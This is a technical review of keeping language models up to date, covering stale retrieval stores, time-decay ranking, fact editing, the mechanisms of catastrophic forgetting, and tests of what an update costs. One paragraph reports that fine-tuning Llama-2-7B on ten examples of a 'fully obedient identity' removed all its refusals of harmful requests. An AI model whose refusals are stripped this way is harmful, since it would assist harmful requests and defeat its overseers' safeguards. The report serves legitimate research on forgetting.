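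These counts show roughly how up to date a document store has to be. Of the 87 medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 51 correctly without a document and 86 with a current one. With an outdated one it kept 12 correct answers, assuming that outdated documents corrected none of its mistakes. Retrieval does more good than harm as long as fewer than 47% of the documents are outdated. For Llama-3.1-70B, the corresponding counts are 64, 87 and 6, and the limit drops to 28%. A model that already knows most of the answers gains little from current documents and can lose many correct answers to outdated ones, so a stronger model needs a more up-to-date store. Most real systems should do better, because here the model saw only one document and every question concerned a rule that had changed.

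Dating the documents does not solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals and gave each model the same old document and question twice, with the current date set once before the rule changed and once after. They subtracted the share of old answers after the change from the share before it, so a model that always switched correctly would score 1. With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.12 and Llama-3.1-70B 0.14. When the prompt also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, they scored 1.00 and 0.94, while the two small models reached only 0.18 and 0.30. A document from 2015 may describe a rule that is still in force, so maintainers should record when a document's content stopped being valid as well as when it was written.

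Software can do some of this recording. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a program that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value. If a new entry has the same subject and relation as an old one but a different value, the program retires the old entry. In tests, a seven-billion-weight model that had to answer gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary retrieval and in 0% to 3% with the new system. Yadav works for the company that developed the system, and each test had only 20 to 30 cases, written from templates that suit the program's rule for retiring entries.

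Similarity search cannot distinguish an update to a stored fact from a restatement of it. In a side result, Yadav compared sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two sentences point in the same direction. Contradictions of a stored fact averaged 0.81 and restatements averaged 0.80. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080", for example, alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

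### Keeping the store current

Many companies answer questions from copies of their live databases, and these copies age too. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulated a company's software licences as employees joined and left, prices changed and contracts came up for renewal. The system refreshed its copies of user records daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. When it was asked 180 questions 28 days after the developers built the store of copies, 4 answers had been true when the data was copied but no longer were, compared with 45 when refreshing was switched off. One day after the build, 7 answers were outdated, with or without refreshing.

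All four errors under regular refreshing concerned prices. The contract terms were up to 29 days old but caused no errors in that run because they rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the refresh interval should depend on how often each kind of data changes. If a value changes ρ times a year and the system refreshes it every D years, the copy is D/2 years old on average, so the chance that it is wrong at a random moment is about ρD/2, provided this is small. A price that changes four times a year has about a 4% chance of being wrong with weekly refreshing and 0.5% with daily.

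In this simulation, running the model cost between 0.3 and 0.8 cents per question, depending on whether its reasoning mode was on. For a real company, maintaining the copies may well cost more.

### Discounting documents by age

A developer who has no record of which documents are still valid can make the search favour newer ones. *Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a document's relevance score by exp(−βΔt), where Δt is the document's age and β is the decay rate. If β is 0.05 per day, this weight halves about every 14 days (ln 2/0.05), and if β is zero, age has no effect.

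They derive the best rate, β, for a quantity that fluctuates around an average, such as the potassium level in a patient's blood. If the level returns to its average at rate κ, the correlation between a reading and the level a time Δt later shrinks as exp(−κΔt). The share of the later variation that the reading explains is the square of that correlation, exp(−2κΔt), so β should be 2κ. The change-rate formula that Elbadry and colleagues tested has the same exponential form, although a football coach is not a fluctuating quantity. In that formula, the chance that a post has not changed hands after Δt shrinks as exp(−ρΔt).

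Syed and colleagues scored their searches by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right item comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. On ICEWS14, a collection of political events, their best reported decay rate was 10, which raised the score from 0.556 to 0.608. In the records of 100 hospital patients, the best rates were 0 for diagnoses, 0.001 for prescriptions and vital signs, and 0.05 for laboratory results.

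The spread from 0 to 10 is a good reason to set a separate rate for each kind of fact, but the numbers do not apply to other systems. They depend on the unit of time, and 10 was the highest rate listed for ICEWS14, so the true optimum may be higher. On GDELT, another collection of political events, the best rate was 0.3. Intuition is also unreliable. Syed and colleagues suggest a rate of about 5 for vital signs when they introduce the method, but the best rate in their own test was 0.001.

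Simply preferring recent documents lowered the score from 0.556 to 0.542 on ICEWS14 and from 0.197 to 0.105 on GDELT. In a complete system where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 897 news questions, it lowered accuracy from 45.0% with ordinary similarity search to 38.1%. This is probably because a question about an earlier year, such as 2019, needs articles about that year rather than the newest ones.

Measuring a document's distance in time from the date in the question works better than measuring it from today. When Syed and colleagues gave the system the correct date for each question, accuracy rose to 48.8%. When the system had to extract the date itself, it succeeded for only 38% of the questions, and accuracy was 45.9%, a gain of about eight correct answers out of 897.

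Chronos uses the same idea, scoring each document as 0.75 times the similarity plus 0.25 times exp(−Δ/180), where Δ is the number of days between the document's date and the period in question. Without this time-aware search, accuracy fell from 96% to 92% on questions about one date and from 71% to 59% on questions spanning several subjects. Every fact in Chronos's store has a date, which makes the task easier than searching ordinary web pages. Ahmed and colleagues also tried re-ranking documents by relevance, recency and signs that something newer had replaced them. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but did little without dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

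### Rewriting single facts

Knowledge editing should in principle correct a fact without a longer prompt or a large training run. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, both from 2022, locate the weights that hold a fact and then change them. For example, if a model answers "Rossi" to a question about a club, researchers disturb the model's processing of the club's name and look for the layers where restoring the original values brings back that answer.

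In such a layer, a weight matrix W multiplies a vector k, which represents the club. The result, Wk, carries what the model has stored about the club to later layers. The editor computes a vector v that would lead the model to answer "Silva" and changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)cᵀ / (cᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The vector c sets which inputs the edit affects, and is chosen to overlap as little as possible with other inputs, but some overlap remains. For another club with vector k₂, the output moves by (v − Wk) times cᵀk₂/cᵀk. If that ratio is 0.05, the other club's output shifts by a twentieth of the full change. One such shift may do no harm, but hundreds can add up.

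Thede and colleagues found that the accuracy of the editing methods ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which writes edits into a separate copy of some weights and chooses between the copy and the original for each question, avoided this early collapse, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen to that of the unedited model. Even the smallest of their eight batches from Wikidata, covering less than three weeks, contained 26,790 changes.

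*ForgetBench* follows individual edits as they age. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetBench*, made 500 edits in sequence, such as changing an invented person's age from 79 to 22, and retested all the earlier ones after every ten. They count an edit's age Δ as the number of edits made since. Their forgetting curve F(Δ) is the share of edits of age Δ that the model still answers correctly, and the half-life is the smallest Δ at which F(Δ) has fallen to half of F(0). The table shows half-lives in edits, with the share of new edits that worked in brackets:

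| Editor | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | none (0%) | none (0%) | 5 (20%) | 6 (12%) |
| WISE | 52 (2%) | 82 (2%) | 25 (10%) | 11 (10%) |
| UltraEdit | 14 (6%) | 15 (6%) | 12 (12%) | 95 (10%) |
| AlphaEdit | 39 (56%) | 236 (98%) | 452 (92%) | over 500 (100%) |

The half-life is misleading without the figure in brackets. For example, WISE has a half-life of 82 edits on Llama-3.1, but only 2% of its edits worked in the first place. AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that should leave stored knowledge unchanged, was the only editor that reliably wrote new facts into most of the models. Its half-life on Llama-3.1 was 236 edits, or about 12 weeks for a maintainer who makes 20 edits a week.

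Even AlphaEdit often taught the model how to answer one wording of a question instead of the fact itself. On DeepSeek-R1, the model still answered 98% of earlier edits correctly in the original wording, but its accuracy on reworded questions was 93 percentage points lower. On Qwen-2.5, the gap was 56 points. Users rarely phrase a question exactly as the maintainer did, so an edit can pass a test that reuses its wording while most users still get the old answer.

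Gu and colleagues also made edits using multiple-choice questions about relations within a simulated social network. Half-lives were much longer for most editors with these questions, but guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If an editor starts below 50%, half its starting accuracy is lower than guessing gives. WISE started at 26% to 40%, so its half-lives of 271 to 448 edits are weak evidence of how well it retains edits.

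Overwriting a fact also removes the record of what was true before. Liu and colleagues used WISE to enter the world's richest person on each of five dates in 2024. The model then answered "Elon Musk" for all five dates, which was right for two. The damage can also be more obvious, as when the two Llama models produced almost no valid words after repeated MEMIT edits. All these editing results come from models with at most eight billion weights.

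### Training on new facts

Further training can change facts, skills and style together, because it adjusts many weights at once. Its failures tend to appear in areas the new data does not cover. The cost depends mainly on the amount of text, and continual pretraining is the most expensive option.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested what a model can do with a fact after training on it. They trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that Zorvathine, an imaginary metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small set of added weights and merged it into the model. Some runs repeated the same statement in two formats. Others used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

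They graded the answers both leniently and strictly. For example, if asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model might reply only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. This recites the fact without using it, so it earns a mark under lenient grading but not under strict grading. After training on a single fact, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points above the strict one with repeated statements, and 3 to 4 points above it with varied examples. Training eight times longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve the model's use of the fact.

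After training on all twenty facts, the model given repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen under strict grading, while the model given varied examples answered 46%. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 24 facts in two styles, either repeating one sentence or using varied examples, and followed each fact with the same ten further facts, again in both styles. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the earlier fact by 38 points, while the style used for the earlier fact had no clear effect. They point out that repeating one sentence changes the weights more than training on varied text for the same number of steps, which may explain part of the result.

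Some trace of the lost facts survived. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, but its log-probability for the statement of that fact was still higher than before training, with 69% of the rise remaining in the median case. Similarly, the 1989 addition network relearned its lost sums faster than it learned new ones. About 69% of the language model's wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later, so it was often answering with the wrong invented fact.

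Even the better method, teaching twenty facts with varied examples, lowered the model's score on 100 questions testing arithmetic, general knowledge and format-following from 81.0% to 62.3%. The updated model answered 77% of questions that required applying or combining facts when the relevant fact was in the prompt, compared with about 46% when it had to rely on its weights. This is strong evidence in favour of retrieval for a handful of isolated facts.

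It is weaker evidence against retraining in general, because most of these facts contradicted what the model had already learned, and each update contained one fact and no older material. The web-data updates by Öncel and colleagues barely changed average scores on general tests. In the Wikidata experiment, low-rank fine-tuning worked notably well for about the first 100,000 changes, but its accuracy then fell towards that of the model without updates. Averaging the weights after each batch prevented most of that decline.

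### Matching the route to the change

The comparisons above all concern facts. The case for using training to handle new skills and broad shifts in language rests on how the methods work and on older, indirect evidence.

| Change | Route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Retrieval; editing only in small numbers and after tests with reworded questions | O'Neill and colleagues: 77% with the fact in the prompt, about 46% from the weights. Gu and colleagues: AlphaEdit lost 5 to 93 points on reworded questions |
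| A fast-moving field | Retrieval, with recorded validity dates and refreshing matched to the rate of change | Thede and colleagues: retrieval beat editing and fine-tuning on 506,035 changes, except in combining facts. Singh and colleagues: 4 outdated answers with refreshing, 45 without |
| A new skill | Fine-tuning on varied examples | Indirect. O'Neill and colleagues: varied examples made facts usable, but the experiment taught no skills |
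| A broad shift in language | Continual pretraining | Indirect. Luu and colleagues (2022): it recovered part of the performance lost to ageing |

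## Why training on new data damages old knowledge

Even a model with only two weights can forget. It multiplies each of the two numbers in its input x by a weight and adds the results, so its prediction is w·x. The weights w start at (1, 0). The old item is the input (1, 0) with a target of 1, which the model predicts exactly. The new item is the input (0.8, 0.6) with a target of 0, but the model predicts 0.8.

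If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error times the input, or 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48). One gradient step of size 1 subtracts this from the weights, which become (0.36, −0.48). The prediction for the new item is now 0.36 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6 = 0, which is correct, but the prediction for the old item has fallen from 1 to 0.36.

The weights (1, −4/3) fit both items, so the model could have learned the new one without forgetting the old. But the loss covers only the new item, and is just as low at (0.36, −0.48). Alternating between the two items would lead to the weights that fit both, with the remaining error shrinking by 36% each round. The 1989 addition network likewise learned all its sums when trained on them in mixed order.

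### Overlapping gradients

In general, a small step on a new item changes the prediction for an old one by about

Δf_old ≈ −η · e_new · (g_old · g_new)

where η is the step size and e_new is the error on the new item. The gradients g_old and g_new show how strongly each weight affects the two predictions. In the two-weight model they are simply the inputs. Their dot product is 0.8, so the change is −1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64. With a new input of (0, 1), the dot product would be zero and the old prediction would stay at 1. Interference therefore requires both an error on the new item and weights that matter to both items. It can also be helpful, if it moves an imperfect old prediction towards its target.

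Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, extend the rule to many items and a complete training run:

Δf_old = −K_on (K_nn + λI)⁻¹ r_new

K_on contains the dot products between the gradients of old and new items, and K_nn contains the dot products among the gradients of the new items. r_new contains the errors on the new items before the update, and λ is the strength of an optional penalty on moving the weights. With one item of each kind and no penalty, the formula gives −0.8 × 1 × 0.8, again −0.64. A developer can compute all these quantities before the update. In tests on image classifiers, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity above 0.99. In two small tests, one to six directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the change in the old predictions.

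The formula is exact only if the gradients stay the same throughout training, as they do when training changes only a network's last layer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the overlap between examples stayed fairly stable in a network learning to recognise handwritten digits. Language models are less predictable. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) made small changes to the weights of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and measured the effect on individual facts. From these measurements they predicted the effects of other small changes, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But when they used the same approach to predict which facts a model would lose over a whole training run, all five of their preregistered predictions failed. In the smallest model, losing a fact took a change to the weights about 18 times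 larger than any they had checked.

Su and Zhang could still calculate an upper limit on the probability of losing a given fact. The limit held in all 112 test conditions when applied only to facts whose response to a nudge changed little during a trial run of the update, relative to the smallest margin in favour of the right answer in that run. Without that restriction, it failed in 14 conditions. Most of the runs lasted only 40 steps. The overlap rule thus explains how the damage begins, but it cannot be used to predict the result of a long update.

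### The output weights of rare words

A language model's last layer has a separate list of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns the preceding text into a hidden state h, and a token's score is the dot product of h with its list. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gives token t probability pₜ, the gradient for that token's list is (pₜ − 1)h when t comes next and pₜh when it does not. Each training step therefore raises the score of the token that came next and lowers all the others.

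Suppose a developer trains an English-speaking model on Korean text. The word "composer" never comes next, so every step lowers its score slightly and none raises it. These pushes are tiny, but the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes of the weights, enlarges them. Most developers use Adam or a close variant, which changes a weight at each step by

η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m and v are running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient is steadily 5 × 10⁻⁸, then m and √v are both 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the weight moves by 83% of the full step η. A gradient a thousand times larger would move it only about 20% further. Gradients that keep changing sign cancel out in m, but the gradients for an absent word all push the same way.

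Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, tested where forgetting arises by freezing one group of weights at a time during training. They trained five models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean text, with no old data, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and computer code. The table shows the percentage of forgetting that freezing each group removed and, in brackets, the change in how much the model learned. The "body" is everything between the input and output weights.

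| Model | Output weights with the smallest gradients | Equal number of body weights | Body weights most needed for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31 (+5) | 11 (+8) | 56 (−41) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 34 (+2) | 0 (0) | 44 (−24) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37 (0) | 3 (0) | 57 (−14) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31 (+2) | 4 (0) | 37 (−9) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51 (+4) | 12 (−9) | 27 (−36) |

Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed a third to a half of the forgetting without reducing learning. In four of the five models, however, freezing a group of body weights removed even more, so Han and colleagues go too far in concluding that forgetting is concentrated in the output weights. But much of the learning also happens in those body weights, and a model that learns less usually forgets less. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that the output weights account for the part of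 the forgetting that a developer can prevent without reducing learning.

The remedy is to raise ε in Adam's formula. If ε is 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸, a weight with a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ moves by only 0.05% of the full step, while one with a gradient of 10⁻⁴ still moves by half. Han and colleagues made this change for the output weights alone. In seven models with up to 12 billion weights, it removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without reducing learning. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rise in loss on old text shrank from 0.63 to 0.20. They excluded an eighth model from this range because its training became unstable at the learning rate they had selected.

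Two other ways of stopping the same drift worked about as well: freezing the output weights of tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new text, and updating a token's weights only when it appears in the current batch. This supports the proposed cause, since the three methods have little else in common. However, when the researchers repeated the Pythia-410M experiment six times, the remedy had little benefit in two runs, and in those runs the model also learned less.

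It also has to be in place during training. Subtracting the shared part of the drift afterwards reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Removing the rest of the drift made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse, apparently because that part had been compensating for the damage.

A maintainer can estimate the risk of forgetting by counting tokens before an update. Han and colleagues calculate what share of the tokens in old text occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For the Pythia models, the share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. Pythia-410M's loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The order was the same in the other two models tested, but the share does not predict how much the loss will rise and is a poor guide for comparing models.

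When the new data were English instructions, which use familiar words, raising ε removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. An English model that trains on English news is closer to this case than to the Korean one, so raising ε would probably help it only a little.

### How sensitive the weights are

The same change to the weights can do much more harm to one model than to another. At the end of pretraining, the slope of the loss on old data is close to zero, so the harm from a small change depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves upwards:

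forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature of the old loss in that direction. In the two-weight model, the squared distance is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64, and the curvature is also 0.64. The formula gives 0.205, which is half the square of the old item's new error. A larger change can do less damage. The weights (1, −4/3) are further from the starting point, with a squared distance of 1.78, but the curvature in that direction is zero, so the old loss does not rise.

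Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model towards flat regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation per step.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (ICML 2026) tested SAM by continuing the pretraining of a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model for 50 billion tokens, once with SAM and once with the usual optimiser. Both models were then fine-tuned on the same data to the same loss. After training on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the fall in average score on general tests was 31% smaller for the SAM model. The fall was 22% smaller after training on another mathematics set and 35% smaller after training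 on general instructions, but SAM did not help when the new data concerned music. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model's average score was slightly lower, at 42.9 against 43.2.

The researchers also stored the weights of both models with only four bits each, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs. This rounding involves no new data, but it also lowers test scores, and the SAM model's scores fell 40% less than the other model's. Sensitivity is therefore already present in the model before the update and is separate from any conflict between old and new text.

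Experiments on smaller models with 60 million weights tested whether curvature explains SAM's benefit. SAM lowered the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights. The formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as an estimate. It was least accurate for the models with the longest pretraining, which most resemble deployed models.

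Longer pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning than a version with less pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this to the gradual lowering of the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) kept much of its benefit in a 60-million-parameter model when used for only the last 10% of training. A maintainer cannot, however, change how someone else pretrained a model.

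### Knowledge that is stored but not expressed

A model can also fail to give an answer that is still in its weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied this with invented people, so that they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They trained a model on statements about the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 people, and then on questions and answers about the same people. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

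To test whether the old facts were gone, researchers briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it could not teach the facts in the test half. If those facts had been erased, the score would have been close to zero. It was nearly 100% for the model after 150 steps of training on the new people, and still 96% at the end of that training.

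They also tested a chat model, Llama-2-7B, that refused all harmful requests in a standard test. Training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity reduced its refusal rate to zero, and training on ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biography test, because refusing is a simple behaviour and ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch.

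Zheng and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the layers closest to the input. Keeping these layers fixed raised the final accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44% without using any old data. Including a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* examined what hides the old facts. The experiment again used invented people, but split the possible answers into two sets. For example, half of the people in pretraining might come from European cities and half from Asian ones, while everyone in the new data comes from an Asian city. Recall of the European hometowns collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned about the new people, then slowly declined. None of the old people appeared in the new data, so the recovery must have drawn on facts that were still stored.

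The collapse happens because gradients overlap. Sentences about hometowns share much of their wording, so their hidden states share a component. At first, every new example pushes the model towards Asian cities, which also shifts the hidden states of people from the old data through the shared component. The model then names an Asian city for nearly everyone, even though the differences between the people from the old data are still largely intact.

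The recovery comes from normalisation, a step in which the network rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. If the part of a hidden state that identifies a person has length 1 and the shared shift has length 3, rescaling shrinks the identifying part to 1/√10 of the total, or about 32%. This does no harm while the model is still guessing about the new people. Once it has learned about each of them, a large shift makes its answers about them less accurate, so further training reduces the shift.

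When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also tested OLMo 2 1B on real facts it already knew. After fine-tuning on new facts lowered its recall, they removed a single direction from the change to each weight matrix in the body of the network. This restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed some of the new facts.

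Without the edit, the old facts in OLMo 2 came back only when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people. They did not come back when the model learned which companies make which real products. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift remained useful and training never reversed it. Facts in the news are often of this kind, so a maintainer can't count on longer training to bring old answers back.

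Hidden knowledge can also disappear later. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped producing French well before the hundredth step, but recovered it immediately if French was added to the training data at that stage. After about 100 steps, its internal representation of French began to degrade, and relearning became much harder. In an artificial language with known grammar rules, the model stopped using the rules missing from the new data before it lost the ability to understand them, and the two losses were several orders of magnitude apart in training steps. The number of steps will differ in other models, but a successful recovery test may hold only for the version of the model tested.

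### Which explanations can hold together

Limited capacity cannot fully explain forgetting, because Rofin and colleagues found that models trained to the same loss on new data forgot different amounts depending on the learning rate. Forgetting caused by limited capacity would be unavoidable, but the other explanations leave room for prevention. Most of them are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. Curvature determines how much a given change in the weights raises the loss on old data, but it does not show which weights are responsible or whether brief retraining would reverse the damage. The SAM experiments measured only loss and test scores, so the knowledge they preserved might otherwise have been either hidden or permanently lost.

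When a model stops giving an answer it used to give, the knowledge may have become inaccessible or been erased, and a recovery test can usually show which. Both can happen to different pieces of knowledge, or at different times, during a training run, as in the English and French experiment.

The studies disagree more seriously about where forgetting occurs. Zheng and colleagues reduced forgetting by freezing the lowest layers. When Han and colleagues froze the six lowest blocks of layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B during training on Korean, the model forgot 2.5% more and learned 11.4% less. The data may explain the difference, because the biographies used the same kinds of questions and answers before and after, while the Korean text left most English words without any examples. If so, forgetting has no single location, and a maintainer has to consider what the new text contains when choosing which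 layers to protect.

Attempts to repair models after training have also had mixed results. Removing one direction from the update restored old facts in OLMo 2, but subtracting the shared drift from the output weights after Korean training recovered almost nothing. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the first edit changed the body of the network and the second changed only the output weights. But finding a shared direction in the weight changes is not enough to show that the damage is reversible. A recovery test with a few English examples would show how much English knowledge the models trained on Korean retained.

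The cause of permanent loss is also unsettled. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* attributes it to changes specific to each fact, in which the hidden state for an old person drifts towards the answers for new people with similar representations. Luo and colleagues instead attribute it to random variation between training batches. If training pushes the weights steadily in one direction, the time needed to move them a given distance is inversely proportional to the learning rate. If the steps are random, they partly cancel, and the time is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. In their experiment with an artificial language, the time until the model stopped using the rules missing from the new data fitted a steady push, while the time until it stopped understanding them fitted random steps. But the new data contained no new rules that could interfere with the old ones.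 An update with new facts could cause loss through both interference and random variation, and neither experiment shows which would be larger in a model that trains on ordinary news.

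## Testing what an update has cost

Nobody can yet predict which facts a particular update will damage, so a maintainer has to test the new version beside the old one before releasing it. Five comparisons cover most of what can go wrong:

| Test | What the maintainer compares | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss by date | Each version on text from each period | Decline on older material |
| Question by question | Old and new answers to the same questions | Losses that equal gains cancel out |
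| Names | Recall of names common in the old data and rare in the new | Lost facts that barely affect perplexity |
| Format | Strict and lenient marking of the same replies | Right answers in a form that other software cannot read |
| Release by release | The new score and that of a fixed early version | Slow decline over many updates |

The tests for forgetting need questions whose answers have not changed, because correcting an outdated answer would otherwise count as a loss.

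### The matrix of scores

A maintainer who keeps every version can test each one on text from every period. The results form a matrix, with one row per version and one column per test period. These invented losses are for a model updated once a year (lower is better):

| | Text of 2024 | Text of 2025 | Text of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2024 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| Version 2025 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.25 |
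| Version 2026 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| Model trained on everything | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

Text from some years is harder to predict than text from others, whatever the model. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the loss of a reference model trained from scratch on all periods. They call the difference regret:

Rᵢⱼ = Eᵢⱼ − E*ⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the loss of version i on text from period j, and E*ⱼ is the reference model's loss on the same text. The regrets in the example are:

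| | Text of 2024 | Text of 2025 | Text of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2024 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Version 2025 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Version 2026 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Three averages summarise the matrix. In-distribution performance is the average of the diagonal, where each version is tested on text from its own period, and comes to (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.00)/3, or about 0.03. Backward transfer is the average below the diagonal, where versions are tested on older text, and comes to (0.15 + 0.30 + 0.15)/3 = 0.20. Forward transfer is the average above the diagonal, where versions are tested on text from after their training, and comes to (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.22. This model learns each new year well, but it forgets a good deal about earlier years and does about as badly on text from later ones.

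Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, had defined backward transfer differently, as the average change in the score on each earlier period since the version that had just learned it. Wang and colleagues later used this form for forgetting. In the example, the loss rises by ((2.25 − 2.00) + (2.15 − 2.05))/2 = 0.175. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used accuracy instead of loss, so a negative number in their results means forgetting.

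A model can score well on backward transfer by never learning much. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks in sequence, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A set of small separate networks, one per task, had a backward transfer of 0.00 because later training did not change the earlier networks. But their average accuracy was only 0.56, while a single network trained on all the tasks in shuffled order reached 0.83. Regret would reveal this weakness but not whether any earlier version was better, so a maintainer needs both measures.

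Neither average is quite right for a release decision. Backward transfer, as Li and colleagues define it, includes versions that users no longer have, and only the last row of the matrix describes the model about to be released. The reference model also requires the full retraining that the update was meant to avoid. The previous version can serve as the reference instead, since subtracting its losses also adjusts for how difficult each period's text is. In the example, the 2026 version's loss is 0.15 higher than the 2025 version's on text from 2024, 0.10 higher on text from 2025, and 0.15 lower on text from 2026.

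An updated model can also score better than zero on regret. Some that Li and colleagues tested had negative regret because they had trained on twice as many tokens as the reference model.

### When gains cancel losses

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before an update and 700 after it:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 640 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 240 |

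The score is unchanged, but the model now gets 60 questions wrong that it used to get right. These are 6% of all questions and 8.6% of its earlier correct answers. The model also gets 60 questions right that it used to get wrong, but these don't help a user who relied on an answer that is now wrong.

Recording each answer also makes the net change easier to measure. If an update has no overall effect, each of the 120 questions that changed is equally likely to have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the standard error of the net change is √120, or about 11 questions (1.1 percentage points). Using separate sets of 1,000 questions before and after the update would give a standard error of about 2 points.

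Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, made this comparison for nearly 30 pairs, each a model before and after a stage of further training. They used close to 100 sets of questions and ran each at least three times. They define forgetting as the share of all questions that go from right to wrong. They call the share that go from wrong to right "backward transfer", but that term already has two other meanings, so "gains" is clearer.

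### Correcting for guesses

Most of their questions are multiple-choice, so some of the changes are lucky guesses that later turn unlucky. Harmon and colleagues estimate the number of lucky guesses from the number of wrong answers. A model that guesses among k options is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is therefore (1 − a)/(k − 1). They multiply this by the error rate after training and subtract the result from the raw forgetting F:

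F_true = F − (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

The method sets negative results to zero. With four options, the model in the example gets 0.30/3 = 10% of the questions right by luck. The correction is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, which reduces the original 6% to 3%. One of the paper's worked examples is wrong. For a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% with raw forgetting of 10%, it gives a corrected figure of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.

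The correction is probably too small. It assumes that the model has only the average chance, 30%, of later missing a question it guessed correctly. But a model that had to guess once will often have to guess again, and then it is wrong three times in four. Suppose it can answer the same 600 questions before and after the update and guesses at the other 400. It gets about 100 of those right each time, for a score of 700. About 75 questions will go from right to wrong, and about 75 from wrong to right. So guessing could account for all 60 losses in the example.

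Running the old version twice on the same questions shows how many correct answers are lost by chance. Only losses beyond that number after the update are evidence of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues made a similar check by counting only answers on which pairs of runs agreed. The results correlated closely with their corrected figures, and the differences between models stayed much the same.

### Losses by training stage

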